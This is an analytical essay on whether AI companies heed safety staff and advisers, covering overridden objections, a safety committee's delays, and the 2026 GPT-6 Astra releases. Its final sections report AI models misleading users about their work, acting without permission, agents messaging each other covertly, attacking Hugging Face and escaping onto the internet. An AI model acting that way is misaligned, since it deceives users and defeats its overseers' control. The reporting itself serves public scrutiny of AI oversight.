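In the Accord, the signatories begin their case for such commitments by arguing that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely and in a way that builds trust, whether or not a law requires it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that internal controls and several layers of audit at every major American lab should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended.

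The signatories also say in the Accord that it may make sense to turn their commitments into laws or regulations as the technology changes. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists earlier voluntary commitments to the White House among the existing building blocks of a national system. OpenAI has also endorsed the state laws' approach as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

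Speed is probably the best argument for the Accord. Its signatories have three months to hire an auditor, whereas the first mandatory audits in Illinois are more than a year away. Detailed technical rules could also be out of date by the time a legislature passes them.

Critics reply that a promise without a penalty lasts only as long as it suits the company and the government of the day. In 2023, the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies on matters such as security testing and information sharing. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories for its article *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* whether they would keep these commitments, and only some said explicitly that they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution predicted that companies would feel less federal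 pressure and that safety would become a lower priority.

Companies made some progress on the earlier commitments. Google and Salesforce published updates on theirs, and MIT Technology Review found that companies had advanced on testing and cybersecurity but had more to do on reporting publicly what their systems could do. FedScoop couldn't tell whether the companies would have done the same without the pledge.

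That doubt matters a great deal for a safety veto. Companies have their own reasons to test their models and protect them from thieves, so they give up fairly little by voluntarily promising to do so. A promise to let safety staff stop a launch constrains them most when an executive badly wants to go ahead, and without a penalty it would be one of the easiest promises to abandon.

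## Have technology companies gone ahead against their safety staff or advisers?

Technology companies have gone ahead against their safety staff or advisers several times since 2022. In some cases an executive heard the objection and launched the product anyway. In others the company skipped its safety review or left reviewers so little time that they could hardly have stopped anything. In one well-documented case, OpenAI told advisers who objected to a product that it would proceed, but later shelved the product.

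Most of the known cases involve OpenAI, probably more because of its many public resignations, lawsuits and leaks than because it overrides safety staff or advisers more often than its rivals do. The strength of the evidence also varies, from a company's own admission to claims by unnamed employees.

| Product | Who objected | What happened | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axon's Taser drone, 2022 | Its outside ethics board, by 8 votes to 4 | Overruled, then paused within days | Statements from the members and the company |
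| Google's chatbot Bard, 2023 | Reviewers in its AI governance team | Overruled | Unnamed employees, and a reply from their manager |
| Meta's AI characters, 2024 | Child-safety staff | Overruled, according to a court filing | Internal messages, whose meaning Meta disputes |
| ChatGPT update, April 2025 | Some expert testers | Overruled, then withdrawn within days | OpenAI's own account |
| Microsoft's Bing chatbot, 2023 | OpenAI, which supplied the model | Overruled | One newspaper report |
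| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | OpenAI, reportedly | Review bypassed | A former employee and journalists; Microsoft later confirmed the test |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Nobody known | Review allegedly bypassed | Sworn testimony and a lawyer's claim |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Safety staff | Review cut to about a week | Unnamed employees; OpenAI concedes part of it |
| ChatGPT's adult mode, 2026 | Its outside advisory council, unanimously | Delayed, then shelved | Leaks; OpenAI confirmed the hold |

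### Objections that executives overruled

Axon is the clearest case because the company and its advisers agree on most of the facts. In the spring of 2022 Axon's ethics board voted 8 to 4 against even a limited police trial of a drone armed with a Taser. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2 Axon announced it was developing Taser drones to stop mass shooters, including in schools. The board had not reviewed this plan, which was much bigger than the trial it had rejected. Members said afterwards that they had pleaded with the company to hold off.

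By June 6 Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, had paused the drone project and nine members of the company's ethics board had resigned. They wrote that Axon had failed to embrace the values they had tried to instil. Smith said the drone was an idea and a long way from a product, and he regretted that members had left before the company could discuss their questions with them.

The board's vote did not prevent the announcement, but the public row led Axon to pause the project within four days. It's hard to say how much the resignations contributed, since many people with no connection to Axon also hated the idea of armed drones in schools. Pausing was also easy, because Axon had nothing to withdraw from sale. It later set up a new advisory council without most of the people who had opposed the project.

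Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Bloomberg reported in April that employees who tried Bard before its release had found it dangerously unreliable. One said its scuba diving advice could kill someone, and another begged the company not to launch it. Members of Google's AI governance team submitted a risk evaluation concluding that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm.

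According to Bloomberg, the team's leader, Jen Gennai, overruled that evaluation. Gennai said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who decided that a limited, experimental launch with extra safeguards and disclaimers was appropriate. In both accounts, reviewers thought the product wasn't ready and the company released it anyway. The accounts differ over who made the decision, which matters when designing a safety board. If Bloomberg is right, the safety team's own leader overruled the objection before the executives who wanted the launch had to answer it.

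Google called Bard an experiment. Calling a product an experiment, a preview or a test makes its launch easier to defend, but the public could still use Bard. Bloomberg's article came out after the launch, and Google kept Bard available.

In January 2026, Reuters reported on internal Meta messages that New Mexico's attorney general had filed in a lawsuit against the company. In early 2024, Meta's child-safety staff warned that the AI companions it was developing for users to chat with could take part in romantic or sexual conversations. They also objected to romantic characters that posed as minors. According to the filing, Mark Zuckerberg approved letting minors use the companions and rejected controls that would have let parents turn them off.

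Meta said the state had picked its documents selectively, and that the same messages show Zuckerberg directing that explicit characters should not be available to younger users. The messages are stronger evidence than anonymous recollections because staff wrote them at the time, but the state, Meta's opponent in the lawsuit, chose which ones to file. Zuckerberg seems to have overridden his staff only in part, accepting one of their concerns, about explicit content, but rejecting the more restrictive remedy. In January 2026, about two years after the warnings and with the case heading for trial, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters.

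The evidence about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is much weaker. Its chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people, including children, around the start of 2026. CNN reported at the time that Musk had been unhappy with restrictions on Grok's image generator, and that three members of the company's small safety team had announced in the preceding weeks that they were leaving. In August, a lawsuit accused xAI of training Grok on confirmed child abuse material, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Accused of Ingesting Real Child Abuse Material* (2026). None of this establishes that a safety employee objected to a particular release and was overruled, so xAI isn't in the table. However, a company with few people left to object might have few recorded objections.

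### The testers who thought something was off

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and made it excessively flattering. The updated model praised bad ideas and encouraged angry or impulsive users. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published a candid explanation on May 2.

OpenAI's standard automated tests of the new version had looked good, and a small group of users who tried it had seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests measured flattery, so the testers had no score to support their concern, and OpenAI launched the model because of the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision.

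The testers had not predicted the harm in any detail, and nobody would want vague unease to stop every launch. But user approval was the wrong measure in this case. It was almost a symptom of the problem, because users may well enjoy flattery in a short trial.

Afterwards OpenAI changed its launch rules. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and even if users liked the new version. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates early. Testers who have only an impression that something is wrong can now cite a written rule, but they have no veto, and the company still decides whether the impression is serious enough.

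OpenAI is the best source on this case, since few companies volunteer that they ignored a warning. Millions of people had seen the failure, so OpenAI had little choice about admitting it, but it could have left out the testers' warning. Unlike in Axon's case, nobody resigned, and the pressure came from users who posted the model's most embarrassing answers.

### A warning from the model's own maker

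In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, that used OpenAI's GPT-4. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to move slowly because it might take time to reduce the chatbot's inaccurate and strange responses (summarised in the Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*). OpenAI's staff knew the model better than anyone at Microsoft, so they were in much the same position as outside advisers.

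The warning proved accurate. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, had disturbing conversations with journalists, and Microsoft soon limited how many replies a user could get in one session. Roach, a technology reporter, noted that the company gradually loosened the limit as it refined the model. Microsoft therefore did some of what OpenAI had asked for, but it tested the chatbot on the public.

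OpenAI also had a commercial interest, since ChatGPT competed with Bing for users. Its warning may still have been sincere, but the rivalry gave Microsoft an easy reason to discount it. Advisers who compete with the company they advise will often have this problem.

### The test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to settle such questions, and it reviewed powerful new models before release. Microsoft told the British government that the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021, before any regulator required them, and had used them for several models, including GPT-4.

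Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told the New York Times that Microsoft quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022. He said some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, and that he was told Microsoft had not waited for the board's approval. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely. The NZ Herald reprinted the article.

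Kokotajlo's account was partly second-hand, and Microsoft disputed it. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said that the India tests had used no OpenAI models. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it. According to Semafor, Microsoft had said in 2023 that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 with earlier models. A reader in June 2024 could reasonably have concluded that Kokotajlo had confused those tests with tests of GPT-4.

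An investigation by The New Yorker in April 2026, which drew on more than 100 interviews and internal documents, contradicted the denial. It found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft had gone ahead without clearance. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* adds that Microsoft later confirmed it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. Bing users there apparently didn't know about the test.

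Nobody asked the board for approval, so it was not overruled. A required approval works only if the company recognises that a test on real users counts as a release, and if somebody notices when the approval is missing. Microsoft could run the test without the board's help, and the board seems to have been unable, or perhaps unwilling, to punish the breach once it found out. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New Yorker that the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

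OpenAI's directors also learned of the test by accident. One of them, Tasha McCauley, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it. It is unclear how much Altman knew. According to Madhyamam's summary, Microsoft kept the test from OpenAI's leadership at the time. But according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which is based on a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, Altman failed to tell the board about it.

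### What the witnesses in Musk v. Altman said

Hagey's book describes a similar problem from the same winter. Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint safety board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

In May 2026, a jury in Oakland heard Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI and Altman of betraying the company's charitable mission. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. She said he was not telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

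Musk's lawyer Steven Molo also contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. OpenAI announced the model, a faster version of GPT-4, in November 2023. Piedmont Exedra reports that Molo put this claim to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofits. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

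Murati's testimony is stronger evidence of what happened than Schizer's answer. She testified under oath and knew first-hand what Altman had told her. She had since founded a competing company, but according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she also testified that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive in 2023, so she wasn't simply an enemy. Schizer was answering a hypothetical question, so his answer is no evidence that the facts were as Molo described them. Murati's testimony supports the claim that Altman misstated the legal advice. It does not by itself establish that the model reached customers without a review, because someone who doubts such an assurance can still send the model to the board.

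Altman said that there had been "misunderstandings" with the directors and that he had not been trying to deceive them, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He also said he was unaware of some of the specific accusations. The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports. The case was about whether OpenAI had wronged its charity and its early donor, so the verdict doesn't settle what happened to any particular safety review.

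Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about OpenAI releasing ChatGPT in 2022 without telling the board. Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. But McCauley made a similar complaint in a recorded deposition, saying the directors doubted they could trust what the chief executive told them.

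OpenAI's board had the right to dismiss Altman and could presumably have ordered him to hold back a product. But it could not use that authority on a launch it hadn't heard about, or one it wrongly believed the safety board had approved. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the directors had formal authority over such launches but not real authority.

### GPT-4o and the one-week review

In the spring of 2024, before launching the original GPT-4o, OpenAI gave its safety staff about a week to test whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe. The company was using a new testing protocol that it had promised would catch such dangers. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry so the company could meet the May launch date its leaders had already set. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

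One of the sources said "we basically failed at the process", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* reports that an OpenAI spokesman admitted the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that the company had cut corners. OpenAI also said that the team had the full support of top executives, according to the Sun Journal's version of the Post's article.

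Both sides agree that the testing was rushed, but they disagree about whether it was good enough. No public evidence suggests that GPT-4o had a catastrophic ability that the tests missed, and the model was much weaker than later ones. In that sense the company's decision turned out well, whether through good judgment or luck.

When leaders set a launch date before safety testing is finished, a safety team that needs two more weeks has to ask for a delay and justify it to people who have already planned the launch. If OpenAI had waited for GPT-4o's test results before choosing a date, executives in a hurry would have had to argue for shortening the tests. The schedule made a formal objection unlikely, so nobody at OpenAI needed to override one.

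Cases in which safety staff have too little time to test a product may be the most common and the hardest to count. An engineer who spends five days on work that needs fifteen may well report, truthfully, that the tests found nothing alarming, so the launch file contains no objection.

### Adult mode

In October 2025, hours after OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. He wanted to "treat adult users like adults". The announcement surprised his employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

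OpenAI briefed the council on the feature, known as adult mode, in January 2026. All eight members opposed it. They argued that erotic chats could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to use the feature. One member brought up users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and warned that the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

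The council's second worry had some evidence behind it. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages automatically, and at one point its system was classifying about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, it would have treated roughly 12 million of ChatGPT's 100 million or so weekly underage users as adults. OpenAI replied that its system performed as well as others in the industry and that none would ever be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The company also planned to allow only text at first.

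OpenAI's employees also worried about compulsive use, chats that drift towards more extreme content, and users giving up real relationships. The company was struggling to permit erotica while reliably blocking scenes of abuse. It had trained its models to avoid sexual content for safety reasons, so it had to undo some of that training.

OpenAI told the council that it intended to launch adult mode despite the members' unanimous opposition. But in early March it postponed the launch again, this time without setting a new date, saying it wanted to concentrate on work that mattered to more users. The company conceded that internal concerns and technical problems had also played a part, but said adult mode was still coming.

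Later that month OpenAI put the feature on hold indefinitely and confirmed this to the Financial Times. It wanted long-term research on the effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding what to do. Employees had questioned whether the project fitted the company's mission, and investors thought it offered too little profit for the risk, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. People inside the company had also discussed scrapping it. OpenAI does not appear to have launched the feature since.

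The timing suggests that the council's objection played some part in stopping adult mode, but not a large one. The feature was already late when the council objected, since Altman had promised it for December 2025 and OpenAI had then moved it to the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI delayed it again in March, weeks after the objection and before the public knew about the vote. It put the feature on hold indefinitely after the Journal's report had made the "suicide coach" remark famous. OpenAI also had other reasons to hold back. It was cutting back generally and had closed its video app Sora in the same week, as The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) points out. It also faced lawsuits over users' deaths, one of which accused ChatGPT of having become "a frighteningly effective suicide coach", according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating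 from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

The council probably mattered most by making the feature harder to defend. An investor who already doubted the profits could add that the company's own experts had unanimously opposed it. If OpenAI had launched the feature and a teenager had come to harm, the vote would have been important evidence in court. Ignoring an advisory vote can therefore harm a company once the vote leaks, even though this council had no right to publish anything that would force OpenAI to respond.

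OpenAI continued to consult the council about other matters. In February, between the vote and the delay, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) credited its experts with helping on a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact to be notified when the adult may need support. The update didn't mention adult mode. By June, OpenAI's page introducing the council listed six members and gave no reason for the change in membership, which may have been unrelated to the vote.

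### The dismissed vice president

In early January 2026, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, who had opposed adult mode. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissal, citing unnamed sources. OpenAI told her she was fired for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*.

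OpenAI says the dismissal had nothing to do with any issue she had raised, TechSpot reports. Outsiders can't tell which side is right. The timing alone proves little, because an employee who objects to a product can also face a genuine complaint from a colleague.

Whatever the truth about her dismissal, it can still discourage other employees from objecting. Those who shared her view of adult mode saw an opponent of the feature lose her job while the company was still planning to launch it. A company that wants to hear objections has a reason to let someone independent review the dismissal of anyone who has recently raised one. Outside advisers have less to fear because they risk losing a part-time council seat rather than a career.

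### What resignation and publicity achieved

Advisers and safety staff who lose an argument can resign, go public, or both. OpenAI's directors had a much stronger option, and in November 2023 they dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. He returned within days, after staff and investors rebelled. McCauley resigned, Toner also left, and the company replaced them.

The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman should not be treated as a failed safety veto. OpenAI later pointed out that an independent review had found that the decision was not based on concerns about product safety or the pace of development (Fortune, 2024). But the directors' complaints included being misinformed about safety reviews, and the outcome must have discouraged others from confronting the chief executive about such reviews. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified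 in the Musk trial that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience of safety.

In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where they had jointly led the team working on how to control AI far more capable than people. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Less than a year after promising the team a major role, OpenAI spread its members across the company. It had already launched GPT-4o and kept it on sale.

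Later that month OpenAI announced a new Safety and Security Committee. It may have planned the committee anyway, because it was starting to train its next major model, but the resignations gave it an obvious reason to act quickly. The reform was modest, since Altman sat on the committee at first and it took more than a year to gain the power to halt releases. If the resignations helped to bring the committee about, it was probably their most lasting effect.

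Kokotajlo told Altman in 2023 that OpenAI should turn its attention to safety. He says Altman claimed to agree but changed little. When Kokotajlo left, he refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him his vested shares, which were worth about $1.7 million and made up most of what he owned.

Vox then revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign such agreements. Altman said he was embarrassed not to have known. In response to the publicity, the company promised within weeks to drop the clause, release former employees from it and let them keep their shares. This made later objections less financially risky, which may have been more valuable than reversing any one launch, because until then the people who knew most had a strong financial reason to keep quiet.

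In June, Kokotajlo and other current and former employees published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously and to stop punishing criticism. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline. Several of its current employees endorsed the letter but withheld their names because they feared retaliation.

Resignations also leave those who stay with fewer allies. Fortune (2024) described an exodus of safety researchers from OpenAI that summer. Each departure may have drawn attention to the problem, but it also removed someone who could have objected to the next release. Campbell left after OpenAI told her it was dissolving her team, which studied whether the company and the world were ready for much more powerful AI. Her resignation could not put much pressure on the company, which had already decided it did not need her team. At Axon, most of the members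 who resigned had voted no, so any board that Axon kept or rebuilt would probably be more willing to approve the next drone.

Public pressure had the most effect where backing down would do the company little harm. Axon's drone was mainly an announcement, and adult mode was a side project that investors disliked. The flattering ChatGPT update was easy to undo because the previous version still worked. Bard and Bing's chatbot were central to a race between Google and Microsoft, and neither company withdrew its product after it became known that people who knew the technology had advised against launching it.

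Publicity also comes late. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India in 2022. The public first heard about the test in 2024, and the fuller account appeared in 2026, when the model was long out of date.

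## When has a safety objection delayed or stopped a release?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had formally asked the company twice by May 2026 to delay a model, according to its chair, Zico Kolter. Four months later, OpenAI withheld a finished model because its own staff had found faults in it. Safety concerns do hold products back, but the public record rarely shows who had the power to block a release.

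### What Kolter told the court

In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever held up a release. On May 12, 2026, he had to answer under oath in Musk's lawsuit. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript: "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Kolter added that on many other occasions, the committee's requests for information or more data before its final review had also ended up delaying the model. He said the company had not pushed back.

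He did not say which models the committee delayed, when, for how long or why. His statement could describe a two-day wait for a missing test or a two-month wait for a new safeguard. The requests may also predate the October 2025 agreements with the attorneys general, under which the committee can halt a release. Kolter told O'Brien that those agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

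The lack of pushback could mean that management accepts the committee's authority, or that the committee asked only for things management could easily grant. Outsiders can't tell an order from a request that the company always grants until the company refuses one. OpenAI was also the defendant, so it benefited from the jury hearing that its oversight worked. Still, Kolter was testifying under oath about events he had taken part in, so the delays themselves are hard to doubt, though their importance remains unclear.

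We may learn more from the informal delays than from the formal ones. A part-time committee with no known staff can't easily prove that a model is dangerous, but it can decline to finish its review until somebody answers its questions. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this gives managers a reason to inform the committee properly, because withholding data delays the release. If managers learn to send the data earlier, these delays will become rarer and the committee will be better informed.

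### How to read a delay rate

Any percentage based on Kolter's testimony would be rough, because OpenAI doesn't publish a list of the releases its committee reviewed. One way to estimate the total is to count only the main language models launched between September 2024, when OpenAI reorganised the committee, and Kolter's testimony. That gives about 13 launches: o1-preview, o1, o3-mini, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o3 (launched together with o4-mini), the downloadable gpt-oss models, GPT-5, and five successors from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5.

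The committee formally delayed two of 13 launches, or 15%. Also counting video generators, specialised coding models and agents that browse the web might bring the total to about 25 launches, which would lower the share to 8%. If informal delays count too, and "many other times" meant five more models from the shorter list, the committee delayed seven of 13, or 54%. The share therefore depends heavily on which launches and delays one counts.

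Even an exact delay rate would be weak evidence of whether the committee is any good. Suppose two companies each bring 100 models to their safety committees. At the first, engineers prepare carefully, so only 15 models have a serious fault, and the committee catches all of them. At the second, engineers are careless and 75 models have a serious fault, but the committee is poorly informed and catches only 15. Both committees delay 15% of models, but the second company releases 60 faulty models while the first releases none.

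The rate at which a committee delays releases is the share of models that reach it with a fault multiplied by the chance that it catches the fault. Outsiders can see the rate but not the two factors. Engineers who expect a strict committee will fix problems before it meets, so a committee could become more powerful and delay fewer models. In the extreme case, it would never need to delay a release, and its record would look the same as that of a committee that is afraid to delay one.

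Problems that emerged after launch would help tell the two companies apart. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made ChatGPT flatter users, falls within the period and was plainly a mistake. But routine updates don't normally need a new review under the company's framework, so the committee may never have seen it. The reasons for the two formal delays and a record of the faults that staff fixed before the committee met would also help. Researchers can study how often the FDA departs from its advisers because those advisers vote in public, whereas OpenAI's committee meets in private.

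### GPT-6 Astra goes out

OpenAI's two big decisions of September 2026 are better documented. The first was to launch GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Less than four weeks earlier, the company had warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that the model might be at the Critical level for hacking.

In between, OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the model's protections. It restarted its largest training run on August 28, once new security requirements were in place. Four days later it announced that Astra had indeed reached Critical and that the safeguards were sufficient for release.

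The company had some evidence for this. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with a cyberattack, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and placed tempting but off-limits targets nearby. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

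However, Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found in simulations that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also said that Astra had become harder to monitor.

OpenAI has said little about how its directors' committee handled Astra's delay and release. It did not mention the committee in its September 1 announcement or in its safety overview two days later. The committee can halt a release, but Astra went out, so it evidently did not use that power in the end. It is unknown whether the committee voted to approve the launch, asked for some of the delay or let the launch date pass without acting.

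The US government also had a chance to object. In June it had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Astra went through a voluntary White House review, and Altman told reporters that officials had not asked for changes to its safety measures, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*.

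### GPT-6.1 Astra stays in

On September 28, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, as soon as October, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. The model wrote better than its predecessors and could finish longer tasks without help.

Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek summary of the Wall Street Journal's interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, says that the model whose release OpenAI cancelled did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It sometimes misled users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

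Jain said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model had fallen short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it described its work to users. Jain called this a trade-off. OpenAI wants models that don't give up when a task gets difficult, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier ones. But a model that persists through obstacles is presumably also more likely to continue when it lacks permission. If so, the fault was partly a side effect of the persistence that made the model attractive.

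It isn't clear who made the decision. Beaumont writes that researchers at OpenAI voiced the concerns. Jain explained the outcome to the press, and the news accounts attribute the decision to the company. None of these sources reports that the Safety Advisory Group recommended against launch, that the directors' committee used its power, or that Altman had to be persuaded. Under the 2025 framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes the decision, so most likely safety staff reported bad results and executives agreed.

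If that is what happened, the case is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders listen to safety staff, at least sometimes. It is weak evidence that the staff could have stopped a launch the leaders wanted, because only a disagreement would test that and nobody has reported one.

It is also unclear which rule the decision was based on. The faults don't fit neatly under the three dangerous abilities in the Preparedness Framework. They fit better with OpenAI's promise, made after the flattering update, to treat deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. Jain mentioned only an "extremely high bar". A more specific standard would help a safety engineer who wanted to hold back the next model.

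OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it rated as Critical for hacking, but held back its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, for lying and overstepping. The difference makes some sense. OpenAI could put filters and monitors around a dangerous ability, and it believed that GPT-6 Astra behaved better than the model before it, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse. But GPT-6 Astra was also less open to monitoring than its predecessor, and OpenAI released it anyway. A decline evidently doesn't block a release automatically, and somebody has to judge which declines matter.

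Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was a limited setback for OpenAI. The announcement came a day before its annual developer conference, where it has often shown new models and where it competes with Anthropic for customers. But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra that same month, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna only the week before, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. A spokesperson said other models would follow soon. The company also planned to reuse the withheld model's base for further training and new GPT-6 models, as InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reports, and to study what had caused the faults.

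Launching a model known for exceeding its permissions would also have been very awkward that week. OpenAI had spent the summer explaining why its agents kept going where they shouldn't, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. In WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), former OpenAI director Helen Toner called the delay a good decision, but doubted that the public could rely on companies to make such decisions with a competitor "breathing down their neck". The adult mode that OpenAI had postponed was also a product it could delay without much harm to its business.

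### A test that had nothing to do with a release

The Hugging Face attack in the summer of 2026 tested the committee's oversight of models that OpenAI had not yet released. Not For Private Gain has reconstructed the decisions that led up to the attack, and at several points somebody could have alerted the directors.

In May, OpenAI employees noticed that agents working on separate tasks were leaving each other messages, but didn't understand what this meant. On June 27, staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to a particular evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On July 4, agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed its hacking evaluations three days later. After the attack, OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had already publicly disclosed the attack.

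Little is publicly known about what the committee was told. OpenAI said that the committee would oversee the investigation, so its members knew about the attack by then, but it isn't public whether they had heard about the messages, the June advice or the crashed server. Kolter's testimony can't settle this because he gave it on the day the agents began using their message board.

Not For Private Gain argues that these were the kind of safety decisions the attorneys general wanted the nonprofit to control. The campaign asked OpenAI to disclose, in the annual public report that the agreements require, how it kept the committee informed as each problem came to light, what the committee did in response, and whether the committee had a part in the decisions that led to the attack.

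The staff's position is understandable, because a committee of part-time directors would be overwhelmed if engineers sent it every oddity, and in May nobody knew that the messages were important. Automated monitoring might have helped, but OpenAI has acknowledged that it was not running its monitors of the models' reasoning on these evaluations.

The June advice is harder to excuse, because somebody considered stopping a test for safety reasons and recommended continuing. Each decision of that kind in effect overrules a small safety objection, so a company could require staff to report all of them to the committee. There would be far fewer of them than oddities.

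None of these decisions was about a release, so the committee's best-documented power, to delay releases, did not apply. The agreements also let it oversee development, but all the delays that Kolter described were to models awaiting release. A committee that first looks at a model during its final review would have learned of the problem too late, even if it could block the release.

OpenAI caught the next known escape within hours rather than a week. On September 20 an agent in training found a way onto the internet and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the company's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. That is longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI's August rule gives teams to rule out a false alarm, though the limit wouldn't have applied if they had already cut off the agent or the breach didn't count as critical.

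OpenAI then halted training, evaluations and any work with tools on its most powerful models. Beaumont quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model involved in the September escape, so its cancellation was a separate decision. The news accounts don't identify who ordered the halt or the cancellation.

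### A call to slow down

Anthropic's call for restraint came from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who published an essay on September 12 urging companies and governments to "pace the frontier". Altman said he agreed, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Four days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and previously worked at OpenAI, wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts drew a huge response, including from lawmakers of both parties. They probably made it easier for Amodei to call for restraint, though he may well have started preparing the essay before Coxon posted.

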